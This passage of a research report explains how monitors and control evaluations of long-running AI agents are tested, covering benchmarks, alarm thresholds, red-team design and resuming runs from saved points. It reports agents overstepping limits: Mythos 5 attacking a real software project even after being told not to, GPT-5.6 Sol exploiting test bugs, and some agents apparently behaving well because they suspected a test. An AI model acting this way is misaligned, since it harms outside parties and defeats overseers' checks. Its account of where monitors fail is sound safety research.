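| The last 50 actions, after every action | Combinations of nearby steps | Earlier permissions, prohibitions and warning signs | 59 million |
| A 500-token running summary and the latest action | Whatever the summary kept | Details that seemed unimportant at the time | 1.7 million |
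| The whole trajectory, once at the end | Everything | The chance to prevent harm | 1.2 million |
| The whole trajectory, every 50 actions | Everything so far | Up to 50 actions' warning | 13 million |
| The whole trajectory, after every action | Everything so far | Nothing, if the record fits into the monitor's context | 600 million |

A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the user asked for it or prohibited it. Monitors that check single actions therefore often read the history as well. *AgentDoG2* tests monitors that see everything up to the proposed action, but not its result. Reading the history gives monitors the missing context, but it takes as much compute as reading the whole trajectory after every action.

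A monitor that sees only a moving window of actions can miss harm that depends on actions far apart, and short tests can hide this weakness completely. Suppose harm depends on two actions that fall at random points in the run. In a run of 1,000 actions, a 50-action window will contain both at once only about 10 percent of the time. In a 50-action episode, it will always contain both, so testers would measure no loss from the window, however many episodes they ran.

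A summary can lose a decisive detail, just as compaction can lose a rule. In one ATBench-Pro scenario, a record contains a vendor's claim that the finance department has approved a payment, and marks the claim as unverified. The summary omits "unverified", and the agent later releases the money. A monitor that read only the summary would see an approved payment.

Reading the whole trajectory avoids these losses. OpenAI added a monitor that does this for its long-running model, and the monitor can pause a session. But the full record of the 1,000-action run is 1.2 million tokens, which may be more than the monitor can process. Longer records also take longer to judge. In *AgentDoG2*, a monitor built for speed took 0.06 seconds on trajectories averaging about 4,000 tokens and 1.46 seconds on those averaging 57,500.

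### ATBench and ATBench-Pro

A monitor may misjudge a run even when it can read the whole record. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge finished runs, using 1,000 constructed trajectories. For each one, software picked a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a kind of harm and some of 2,084 available tools. A planning model turned these into a scenario, and language models wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' simulated outputs. Many scenarios have a safe and an unsafe version, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising a risky subject. In some scenarios, an early stage sets up a condition that becomes dangerous only later.

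Each trajectory has one overall label, safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones also have detailed labels for the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the harm. Five reviewers checked the whole set and changed 5 of the overall labels and 165 of the detailed ones. The final set has 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories.

ATBench-Pro, from *AgentDoG2*, also has 1,000 trajectories, but they average 48.98 tool calls and 57,510 tokens. Its builders started from records of real, harmless work, inserted a risk partway through, and had models simulate the rest in both safe and unsafe versions. A checking model sent faulty steps back for repair. Two annotators then reviewed every trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators changed none of the safe-or-unsafe labels but corrected 184 of the more detailed labels.

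*AgentDoG2* reports each monitor's accuracy and its F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe trajectories caught with the share of flags that are correct. The approximate rates below follow from those two scores and the percentage of all trajectories that are unsafe. That percentage must be about 40 for ATBench-Pro, because monitors that flag almost nothing are right about 60 percent of the time.

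| Monitor | ATBench: unsafe caught | ATBench: safe flagged | ATBench-Pro: unsafe caught | ATBench-Pro: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 76% | 20% | 98% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60% | 28% | 85% | 20% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 6% | 63% | 3% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 46% | 28% | 60% | 13% |
| AgentDoG2 8B | 81% | 34% | 61% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

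Catch rates on ATBench, the shorter set, are a poor guide to catch rates on ATBench-Pro, the longer one. GPT-6.1-Sol caught almost every unsafe trajectory in ATBench-Pro, but it also flagged most of the safe ones. AgentDoG2 8B, which its developers trained for this kind of judgement, became much less likely to flag anything on the longer set, and Qwen3.5-9B's catch rate fell by more than three quarters. A company that chose its monitor on ATBench alone would probably have preferred AgentDoG2 8B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught more of the unsafe trajectories in ATBench-Pro.

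Length may not be the cause, because the two sets also differ in their scenarios and construction. Within ATBench, Li and colleagues looked separately at long trajectories in which the danger is delayed. GPT-5.4 judged 96 percent of these correctly, compared with 85 percent of all unsafe trajectories. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B judged only 6 percent of the long, delayed trajectories correctly, compared with 21 percent of all unsafe ones. Delay and length seem to reduce the accuracy of weak monitors far more than that of strong ones. Testers could isolate the effect of length by placing the same harmful passage in otherwise harmless records of 50, 500 and 5,000 actions.

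Monitors are worse at identifying what went wrong in a run than at detecting that it was unsafe. Averaged over three labels (the source of the risk, the failure and the harm), GPT-6.1-Sol chose the right category for 30 percent of the unsafe trajectories in ATBench and 45 percent in ATBench-Pro. On 50 ATBench trajectories, three human annotators agreed with the final labels 85 percent of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, and 67 percent on the failure. A reviewer who receives an alarm about a 1,000-action run also needs to know which actions to look at. Neither benchmark tests whether monitors can identify those actions, because the labels apply to whole trajectories.

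Both sets measure how well judges perform, not how often agents misbehave. Li and colleagues deliberately made half of ATBench's trajectories unsafe. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, since many of the safe trajectories contain a risk that the agent handled well. The catch rates could be higher than they would be in a control evaluation, since these tests had no red team.

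### TRACE: compressing the evidence but keeping the record

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the focus of a summary with the completeness of the full record. Their method uses two language models, called the Compressor and the Reader.

1. The software converts the whole trajectory into embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model takes as input. It adds 16 extra embeddings, called query tokens, at the end.
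2. The Compressor processes the sequence. Each query token can draw on any part of the trajectory, and training adjusts the query tokens to pick up signs of risk.
3. The software keeps only the Compressor's outputs at those 16 positions. These outputs are the compressed evidence, *S*.
4. It attaches *S* to the full trajectory and gives both to the Reader.
5. The Reader's final output, *h*, yields the probability that the trajectory is unsafe, σ(*w*·*h*). Here *w* is a set of learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

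Training requires only a safe or unsafe label for each trajectory. It changes the query tokens, the weights *w* and some small modules added to the Compressor, but leaves the two language models otherwise unchanged.

A running summary has to choose what to keep before anyone knows how the run will end. The Compressor chooses after seeing the whole run, and the Reader can still look up anything the Compressor left out.

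Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the same model directly on labelled trajectories, and with MAGE, a monitor that keeps a running memory of 512 tokens. TRACE was the most accurate method with all four base models on all three main test sets. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 91.6 percent on ASSEBench, against 83.1 percent for MAGE and 80.2 percent for fine-tuning. On R-Judge, where trajectories are only a few turns long, it led by about one point.

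They also sorted a set of long trajectories by the kind of evidence that made them unsafe. These were the accuracies with Qwen3-8B:

| Evidence | Fine-tuning | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: at most three decisive passages in a long harmless text | 57% | 61% | 70% |
| Delayed: an early sign matters only because of something at least four turns later | 54% | 52% | 71% |
| Compositional: every passage is harmless alone | 52% | 50% | 70% |

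MAGE did worse on delayed and compositional evidence than on sparse evidence, as one would expect of a monitor that must select early what to store. TRACE performed about the same on all three types, missing nearly 40 percent of the unsafe trajectories in each.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the Reader uses the compressed evidence by replacing it with evidence from a different trajectory that had the same label and a similar length. Accuracy on one test set fell from 92 to 82 percent, so accuracy depends partly on having evidence from the trajectory being judged.

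In a separate test of text length, MAGE's score fell from 78 to 55 percent as the text grew to more than 8,000 words, while TRACE's fell from 79 to 76 percent. But the researchers sorted the paragraphs so that the most relevant came first, and evidence in a real run doesn't arrive in that order. The longest texts were also only about a fifth as long as an average ATBench-Pro trajectory.

TRACE has not been shown to handle runs of that length. In the experiments it could read at most 32,000 tokens, little more than half of an average ATBench-Pro trajectory. It judges complete trajectories, and Hong and colleagues leave runs in progress to future work. It needed about twice as much memory as the fine-tuned model. People can't read the compressed evidence, so a reviewer can't use it to see why TRACE raised an alarm. Hong and colleagues add that their tests leave out features of real deployments,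 such as complex permissions and multiple users, and that TRACE may do worse on kinds of risk missing from its training data.

TRACE's mistakes show how much judging a run depends on what the user authorised. It missed an agent that was asked to read an email and also sent the user's flight details to an outside address. It wrongly flagged an agent that, at the owner's request, set a home alarm to switch off when the owner's phone joined the Wi-Fi.

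### False alarms and the alarm threshold

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 63 percent of harmless 1,000-action runs (1 − 0.999^1000). In a test with 50-action episodes, the same monitor would flag only about 5 percent of the harmless ones.

Even on its best test set, AgentDoG-Step 4B, the best overall of the action-level monitors in *AgentDoG2*, misjudged 1.2 percent of actions, and almost all of those errors were false alarms. At that rate, it would flag about 45 percent of harmless runs of 49 actions and raise about 12 false alarms in a harmless run of 1,000 actions.

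Making the monitor less sensitive means raising its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags an action. Suppose every hostile run contains one decisive action, and the monitor catches 80 percent of these at the setting that flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions. If the suspicion scores of harmless and decisive actions follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold has these effects:

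| Harmless actions flagged | Harmless 50-action episodes flagged | Harmless 1,000-action runs flagged | Decisive actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.005% | 0.3% | 5% | 48% |

Testers who can accept false alarms in 5 percent of harmless episodes would use the setting in the top row and estimate that 20 percent of attacks get through. A company that can accept false alarms in 5 percent of its 1,000-action runs has to use the setting in the bottom row, where 48 percent of attacks get through. The testers' estimate is therefore less than half the company's actual rate, even though the monitor and the attacks are the same.

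Keeping the lower threshold would not solve the problem if reviewers were short of time. The monitor would flag about 630 of every 1,000 harmless runs. If reviewers could examine only 50, they would read about 8 percent of the flagged runs and miss most of the attacks the monitor had flagged.

The calculation changes if false alarms cluster, for example because an agent keeps using a harmless command that the monitor flags. If false alarms came in groups of ten, only about 10 percent of harmless runs would contain any, though the total number of alarms would be the same. Catches can be correlated too, so testers need to measure both rates on whole runs. They also need to use the same threshold for both, because changing the threshold changes both rates.

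### Reviewing transcripts in stages

A company with too many transcripts to study closely can use a quick check to select some for closer review. After the hacking-exercise incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

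The first stage makes false alarms manageable. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have 9,200 false alarms to read, compared with 481,000 if the model reviewed every transcript. But the second stage can't catch harmful transcripts that the first leaves out. If the first stage passes on 95 percent of harmful transcripts and the second catches 90 percent of those, the search finds 85.5 percent of them overall.

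Anthropic's earlier search failed at the selection stage. An AI agent carried out the search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search led to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, but the agent had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found among them a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewing model could not have found this incident, however good its judgment, because the transcript was not among the 141,000 it reviewed.

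The later stage can also fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews actions after the fact on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could. That reasoning wrongly described the environment as simulated. A different monitor, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66 percent of the actions in that run and 55 percent in the Opus 4.7 case, but only 7 percent in an incident involving an internal research model. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be so low because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor's instructions allowed.

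The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but four is a small number. If the incidents were independent, a search that finds only 47 percent of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty. The company also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and the first stage of the search looked for internet access, which all four had in common. Harm that didn't require internet access, such as sabotaging code inside a closed environment, could have been among the 98 percent of transcripts that Claude never reviewed.

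## Red-teaming over runs as long as deployment

The most direct way to find out whether safeguards hold over a long run is to have a red team attack them for that long. Suppose a company wants an agent to work alone for 100 hours moving its web shop to a new payment system, and its main worry is a leak of customer records. In a full-length test, a red-team agent gets the same assignment, hours and safeguards, and the testers measure how often it leaks the records.

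### Designing the test

The testers begin by writing down which deployment the test represents and what claim it should support. They need a claim they can test, such as "the agent has less than a 5 percent chance of leaking customer records in a 100-hour run", rather than "the agent is safe". OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim, because results depend on the agent's tools, context, budget and surrounding software as well as on the model.

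Next, the testers match the test to the deployment. The agent needs the same tools, access rights and token budget, and the same model writing its summaries at compaction. Human review has to match too, so if the company's reviewers go home at six, the test should include four nights without them. If the work were compressed into one office day, a reviewer would be available throughout.

The red team decides when to attack, by what route and how long to prepare. It should know how long the run will last, since an agent that expects to be stopped after an hour has little reason to plan ten hours of preparation. It isn't allowed to change the safeguards or neglect the payment system. Practice runs let it learn which attempts fail. A deployed agent might not get to practice, but nobody knows what it could work out for itself, so giving the red team this advantage is a reasonable precaution.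 The testers also need full-length runs with an honest agent to set the monitor's threshold.

All of this takes place inside an outer barrier that is separate from the safeguards under test. If the monitor misses a leak, the barrier has to keep the records from reaching anyone.

The testers score whether the records left the company's systems. They also score the steps along the way, including when the agent first gained access to the records, how many attempts the safeguards stopped and how quickly reviewers answered alarms. If they scored only leaks, a run in which the agent never found the database would get the same score as one in which it had already copied the records when time ran out.

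Testers should fix the scoring rules in advance, because the result can depend on them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Testers face the same choice in a control evaluation when an agent reaches the records through a flaw that exists only in the test, and they can report the result with and without counting it as a success.

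Finally, they report the time to first failure as well as the failure rate. If safeguards fail in a fifth of runs, the company can do more about failures after hour 90 than about failures in hour 3, because it can avoid the late ones by shortening the runs.

### Runs that stop before any failure

Some runs will end early, and how to count them depends on why they ended.

| Why the run ended | How to count it |
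|---|---|
| A server fault, or the testers' money ran out | No failure up to that point, and no evidence about the rest |
| The agent finished the assignment | A complete run without a failure |
| The safeguards caught the attack and shut the agent down | A complete run without a failure |
| The outer barrier stopped a leak that the safeguards had missed | A failure at that hour |
| A tester stopped the run because it looked dangerous | Both ways, once as a failure and once as a clean run |

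Suppose the testers plan ten runs of 100 hours. One fails at hour 30 and another at hour 60, server faults stop three at hour 40, and five reach the end. The failure rate is 20 percent if the testers count the interrupted runs as clean, and 29 percent (2 in 7) if they leave them out.

A better method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each run for as long as it lasted. At hour 30, one of ten runs failed, so 90 percent got past that point. At hour 60, one of the six runs still going failed, so five-sixths of those continued. Multiplying the two gives a 75 percent chance of reaching hour 100 without a failure, or a 25 percent risk of failing by then.

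The method assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued much like the others. That assumption fails if, for example, the servers crashed because the agent was overloading them in its search for the records. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. Even with no interruptions, two failures in ten would be compatible with a true risk of about 3 to 56 percent.

### Ten long runs or a thousand short ones

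With 1,000 hours of agent work, testers can do 10 runs of 100 hours or 1,000 runs of one hour. If no run fails, either choice bounds the risk of failure in a 100-hour run at about 26 percent, but the short runs do so only if the hourly risk stays constant throughout a run. The short runs also show that the risk in the first hour is below 0.3 percent, which the long runs can show only under the same assumption.

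The two choices also reveal different weaknesses. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming every run uses a different task.

| Weakness in the safeguards | 1,000 runs of 1 hour | 10 runs of 100 hours | 500 short and 5 long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.1% per hour | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One task in 50 has a blind spot that causes failure in the first hour | Almost 100% | 18% | Almost 100% |
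| 30% of runs fail, but only after hour 50 | 0% | 97% | 83% |

Splitting the hours loses little in any row, so it is a sensible choice for testers who don't know which weakness they are looking for. It is worse for showing that the risk is low, because five clean long runs are consistent with a risk of up to 45 percent. To support a claim that the risk is below 5 percent, the testers would need 59 clean long runs, or 5,900 hours.

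The same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of time to generate. With enough machines, a thousand one-hour runs can finish within an hour, but a 100-hour run takes four days no matter how many machines are available.

### A ladder of lengths

Testing at several lengths shows how the risk grows between the short runs and the long ones. A convenient ladder has rungs at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 hours, each roughly three times as long as the last. Spending about 1,000 hours on each rung gives these results:

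| Run length | Runs | Upper bound if none fail | Expected failures, hazard 0.5% per hour throughout | Expected failures, hazard rising to 2% after hour 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 hours | 333 | 0.9% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 hours | 100 | 3.0% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 30 hours | 33 | 8.7% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 26% | 3.9 | 7.9 |

The two hazards produce identical results on the first four rungs, so testers can distinguish them only by using the 100-hour runs. If eight of those ten runs failed, the testers could reject the constant hazard, which would produce eight or more failures in only about one in a hundred such tests.

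The comparison works only if every rung uses the same web shop, tools, safeguards and harmful outcome, with only the amount of work changing. For a one-hour run, evaluators can assign a small, self-contained part of the payment project, or assign the whole project and stop after an hour. These can give different results, because a large assignment may change how an agent works from the start, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic chains. Running some of each would show how much the size of the assignment matters.

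Testers also need to control when the agent gets access. If it can reach the customer database only from hour 40, it can't leak the data in the short runs, and the failure rate will jump at the top rung even if the agent and monitor never change. Testers can isolate the effect of length by granting access from the start on every rung, but to estimate the deployment's real risk, they should grant it when the company would.

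A company that later wants 300-hour runs has to extrapolate from shorter tests. This is easier to justify if tests of several lengths produced failures and the hazard per hour stayed level or fell as runs got longer. If no test produced a failure, there is no trend to extrapolate. It also helps if all the known changes that occur during a run, such as compaction or password renewal, happened many times within 100 hours. If the company reorganises its files once a month, a 100-hour test will probably not include a reorganisation.

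The testers can also check their forecasting by using the four lower rungs to predict the results of the longest runs before starting them. A correct forecast from 30 hours to 100 gives some support for a similar step to 300, but hardly any for a step to 10,000. The strongest justification for extrapolating is a limit that does not depend on time, such as an environment with no outside connection.

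### Published tests lasting hours, days or weeks

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models ran without their developers' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test interrupted its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

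Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours and the model had worked the same way, it would have scored 0 out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12.

Other tests last far longer. The AI company Emergence built Emergence World, a simulation in which researchers follow several agents for weeks or months as they interact across more than 40 environments, with live news and weather from the real internet. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that some agents committed crimes in the simulated world, and that the researchers attribute this to the agents having ample time to develop distinct traits. But each agent's surroundings, including the other agents, also change over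 those weeks. Emergence could separate the effects of an agent's history from those of its surroundings by placing a new agent in a world that has already run for a month. If the new agent soon behaves like the others, its surroundings matter more than its history.

None of these is a control evaluation. Zero Energy comes closest, because its agents had orders to attack a defended network, but they did not have to do an honest job at the same time or hide their purpose from a monitor and human reviewers. The test is strong evidence of what an attacker can do in several hours, but weak evidence of whether a monitor and reviewers would catch it. The simulated businesses described earlier involve long, realistic work, but nobody in them is trying to cause harm.

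### Cost and the pace of new models

Long tests are expensive mainly because of the human labor they need. Faisal reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy. At $50 each, 59 runs would cost about $3,000. If each run also needed eight hours of human review, the review would take 472 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one person. Testers can spread the cost of building an environment by reusing it with other harmful outcomes, safeguards and models.

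Models may outgrow a test before it has been useful enough to justify the work of building it. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build such a range. A company may also be using a different model by the time it has tested one over many long runs.

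This is a serious problem for measuring capability, because a test that every model passes can't rank them or find their limits. It matters less for a control evaluation, which tests the safeguards, because an agent that can reliably break into a network makes a better red team than one that can't. Evaluators can therefore use a range that models have solved to test monitors and reviewers. AISI planned a step in this direction after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a range that did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. It said future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response.

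A new model makes an old safety estimate less reliable. Testers can repeat a few of the longest runs with each new model and treat the old estimate as out of date if the new model succeeds more often or sooner.

### Simulations that contradict themselves

Testers often use a language model to play the customers, colleagues and outside websites that an agent deals with. Over a long run, the simulation may contradict earlier events. A colleague who approved a change on Monday might deny it on Wednesday, or a deleted file might reappear. If one step in a thousand contains a contradiction, about 5 percent of 50-step runs will include at least one, compared with over 99 percent of 5,000-step runs.

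Using real software avoids much of this. A real database keeps its records without a language model having to track them, so testers can use the model to simulate only the people and give it a written list of established facts. Live feeds like those in Emergence World are consistent because they are real, but later runs will receive different news. Testers who need to compare runs can record a feed once and replay it.

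Some contradictions will still get through. Testers can then count the run only up to the first serious one, as they would with a server fault. This may again cut short the most informative runs, because an agent that probes its surroundings, perhaps looking for a way to do harm, will probably expose more contradictions.

### Agents that suspect a test

Contradictions can also reveal to an agent that its world isn't real. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes, or says it believes, that someone is testing it, and a long run gives it more time to do so. If an agent has a 2 percent chance per hour of noticing a clue, it will notice at least one in 2 percent of one-hour runs and 87 percent of 100-hour runs. A long test can therefore be less realistic than a short one in this respect. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warned that future models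 with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection.

The problem is less serious for a red team, which is told to attack whether or not the world is real, than for tests of how an agent behaves when nobody has told it to cause harm. An agent may behave well for 100 hours because it suspects it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether such suspicion or better training explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

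Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

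To interpret good behaviour, testers can note when an agent first mentions being tested and report results from before and after that point separately. This won't reveal suspicions the agent never writes down. Records of real deployments are a useful check, because an agent that behaves much better in tests than in comparable real work is probably responding to the test.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

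A realistic test of a dangerous agent can itself be dangerous, as AISI's incident in July showed. Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, came from a configuration error. Anthropic reports that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, and that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Testers therefore need to check whether the agent can actually reach the internet, both before and during a run, because settings can change over several days.

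AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and could then resume most of its testing. Internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, but AISI now expects staff to justify it in each case. The institute also committed to checking that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, which should prevent the faulty instructions that made some of the July runs so hard.

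The principle behind these changes, AISI (2026) writes in its later investigation, is that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, similarly warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. In a 100-hour run, a one-hour credential needs about a hundred renewals, and each is a chance to check whether the agent should still have access.

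Containment makes the test less realistic. An agent that can reach only a copy of the internet has fewer ways to attack than one with real internet access, so a test that finds no successful attacks may not apply to a deployment with open access. The simplest remedy is to give the deployed agent the same restrictions. If that would make it useless, the testers can add realistic copies of the sites it needs and limit their claim to attacks that those copies make possible.

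### Access for outside testers

Outside testers usually can't reproduce a company's longest runs, because these depend on internal models, software and records. METR wrote in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that nobody can check from the outside whether training is merely teaching models to evade the monitoring system. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers had given it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

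On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme of embedded assessors, who are outside researchers working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations:

- METR will look for abnormal behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training in which a model's successful actions are rewarded.
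- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert alignment or control during training, evaluations and internal deployment, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
- Goodfire will analyse signals inside the models and monitor training, 金融界 reports.
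- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Apollo Research's part is the most relevant to long runs because it includes internal deployment, where agents do real work. Transluce will also receive many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Such records could help testers choose realistic lengths, tasks and review arrangements for a full-length test, but OpenAI has not announced that any of the four will run one.

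Critics consider the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

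Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. The most important restriction for long runs is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The OpenAI model that worked for days or weeks was used only internally when its failures came to light.

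## Testing from saved points in long runs

Most of a full-length test passes before the agent reaches the situations that testers want to see. If the danger comes in the last ten hours of a 100-hour run, each test includes 90 hours of ordinary work. To avoid repeating those hours, testers can save the state of the run at hour 90 and resume from there many times. The continuations differ because models generate text partly at random, so each one is a new sample of what could happen after that point.

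Suppose an agent has no chance of failing in the first 90 hours of a 100-hour run and a 1 percent chance per hour after that. Ten full runs contain 100 risky hours and have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one failure. With the same 1,000 hours of agent work, testers could do five full runs and then resume each one ten times from hour 90. They would then have 550 risky hours and a 99.6 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

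This gain depends on every run carrying the same risk. If only one run in ten becomes dangerous, five full runs have a 41 percent chance of including at least one dangerous run, and ten have a 65 percent chance. Resuming a harmless run more times doesn't raise that chance. Testers therefore need saved points from many different runs to estimate a failure rate. They can take all their samples from a single run if they want to understand one incident.

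### What a saved point has to contain

The agent's context is easy to store because it is only text, but its files and running programs are harder to store. *MiRL* (2026) resumes runs from the points where agents misbehaved to train them to correct their mistakes. According to the paper, the recorded data keep the text but not the container (the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run), because saving a copy at every step would take too much storage. Rerunning the recorded commands may not rebuild the container exactly, since the same command can give different results depending on the time, chance or the network.

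Testers can instead copy the whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes agents that try several possible actions on restored copies of their machine before committing to one. Of 237,709 states, 0.97 percent were mismatches. If mismatches occurred independently at that rate, a test with 50 continuations would have about a 39 percent chance of including at least one.

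A copy of a machine doesn't include the outside world, so restoring it can't undo an email the agent sent or make the colleague who received it forget the message. Testers have to simulate anything they can't restore.

A control evaluation also needs to restore the state of the safeguards. By hour 90, the monitor may have a summary of the agent's earlier behaviour, and reviewers may have used up most of their time on false alarms. If testers restore the agent but start with a monitor that has no summary and reviewers who have all their time left, they are testing different safeguards from the ones the company would have at that hour.

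Compaction is a convenient time to save, because the agent continues from little more than a summary and its files. Testers could also save at regular intervals, and whenever the agent gains new access or sets off an alarm. Saves made at regular intervals are better for estimating how often something happens, because saves tied to notable events will overrepresent trouble.

### Resuming, altering and questioning

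At hour 90, the agent that is moving a web shop to a new payment system has access to the customer database and a file of notes about how the company reviews changes. Testers can resume copies of the run unchanged to measure how often the agent leaks records from that point on. To find out whether the notes affect the leak rate, they can delete the file from half of the copies and compare the results. They can also ask a copy whether it may export customer records and then discard that copy, as Ding and colleagues did in their study of drift.

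For a control evaluation, the most useful change is to insert the red team's instructions at the saved point. The attacker then starts with every tool, note and permission an honest agent has built up over 90 hours, but it lacks anything a hostile agent would have secretly prepared in that time. Testers therefore also need saved points from runs that the red team controlled from the start.

### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

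AISI used all three techniques to investigate the Mythos 5 agent that attacked an outside software project in July. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code and compacted it into a summary, using the same process as the original test. They corrected wording in the summary that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's developers were not authorised targets. In each continuation, the agent resumed from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, and a language model without internet access simulated the results of the agent's commands.

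With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 samples. Even allowing for chance, the true rate from that point is very probably above 89 percent. The researchers then added a section that told the agent not to attack and to undo what it had already done. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, or 12 percent, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent. (These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

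The direct order had a far larger effect than the clarifications, although one of those already said that the targets were out of scope. The order also came at the end of the summary, after a list of next steps in which the agent planned to continue the attack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order's wording from that of its position. Testers could separate them by moving the order to the top. They could also delete the list of next steps to see whether the agent was mainly following its own plan. AISI notes that such limits would usually appear in the system prompt or the user's request, not in a summary, so the 12 percent figure may not apply to a prohibition given in the normal way.

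These rates come from one point in one run. They measure how likely the agent was to continue once it had prepared an attack, but not how often an agent would get that far. To estimate the risk of a whole run, testers would have to multiply the two. The measured rates are consistent with Anthropic's replays, in which edits made late in the attack had little effect.

### What the models said and what they did

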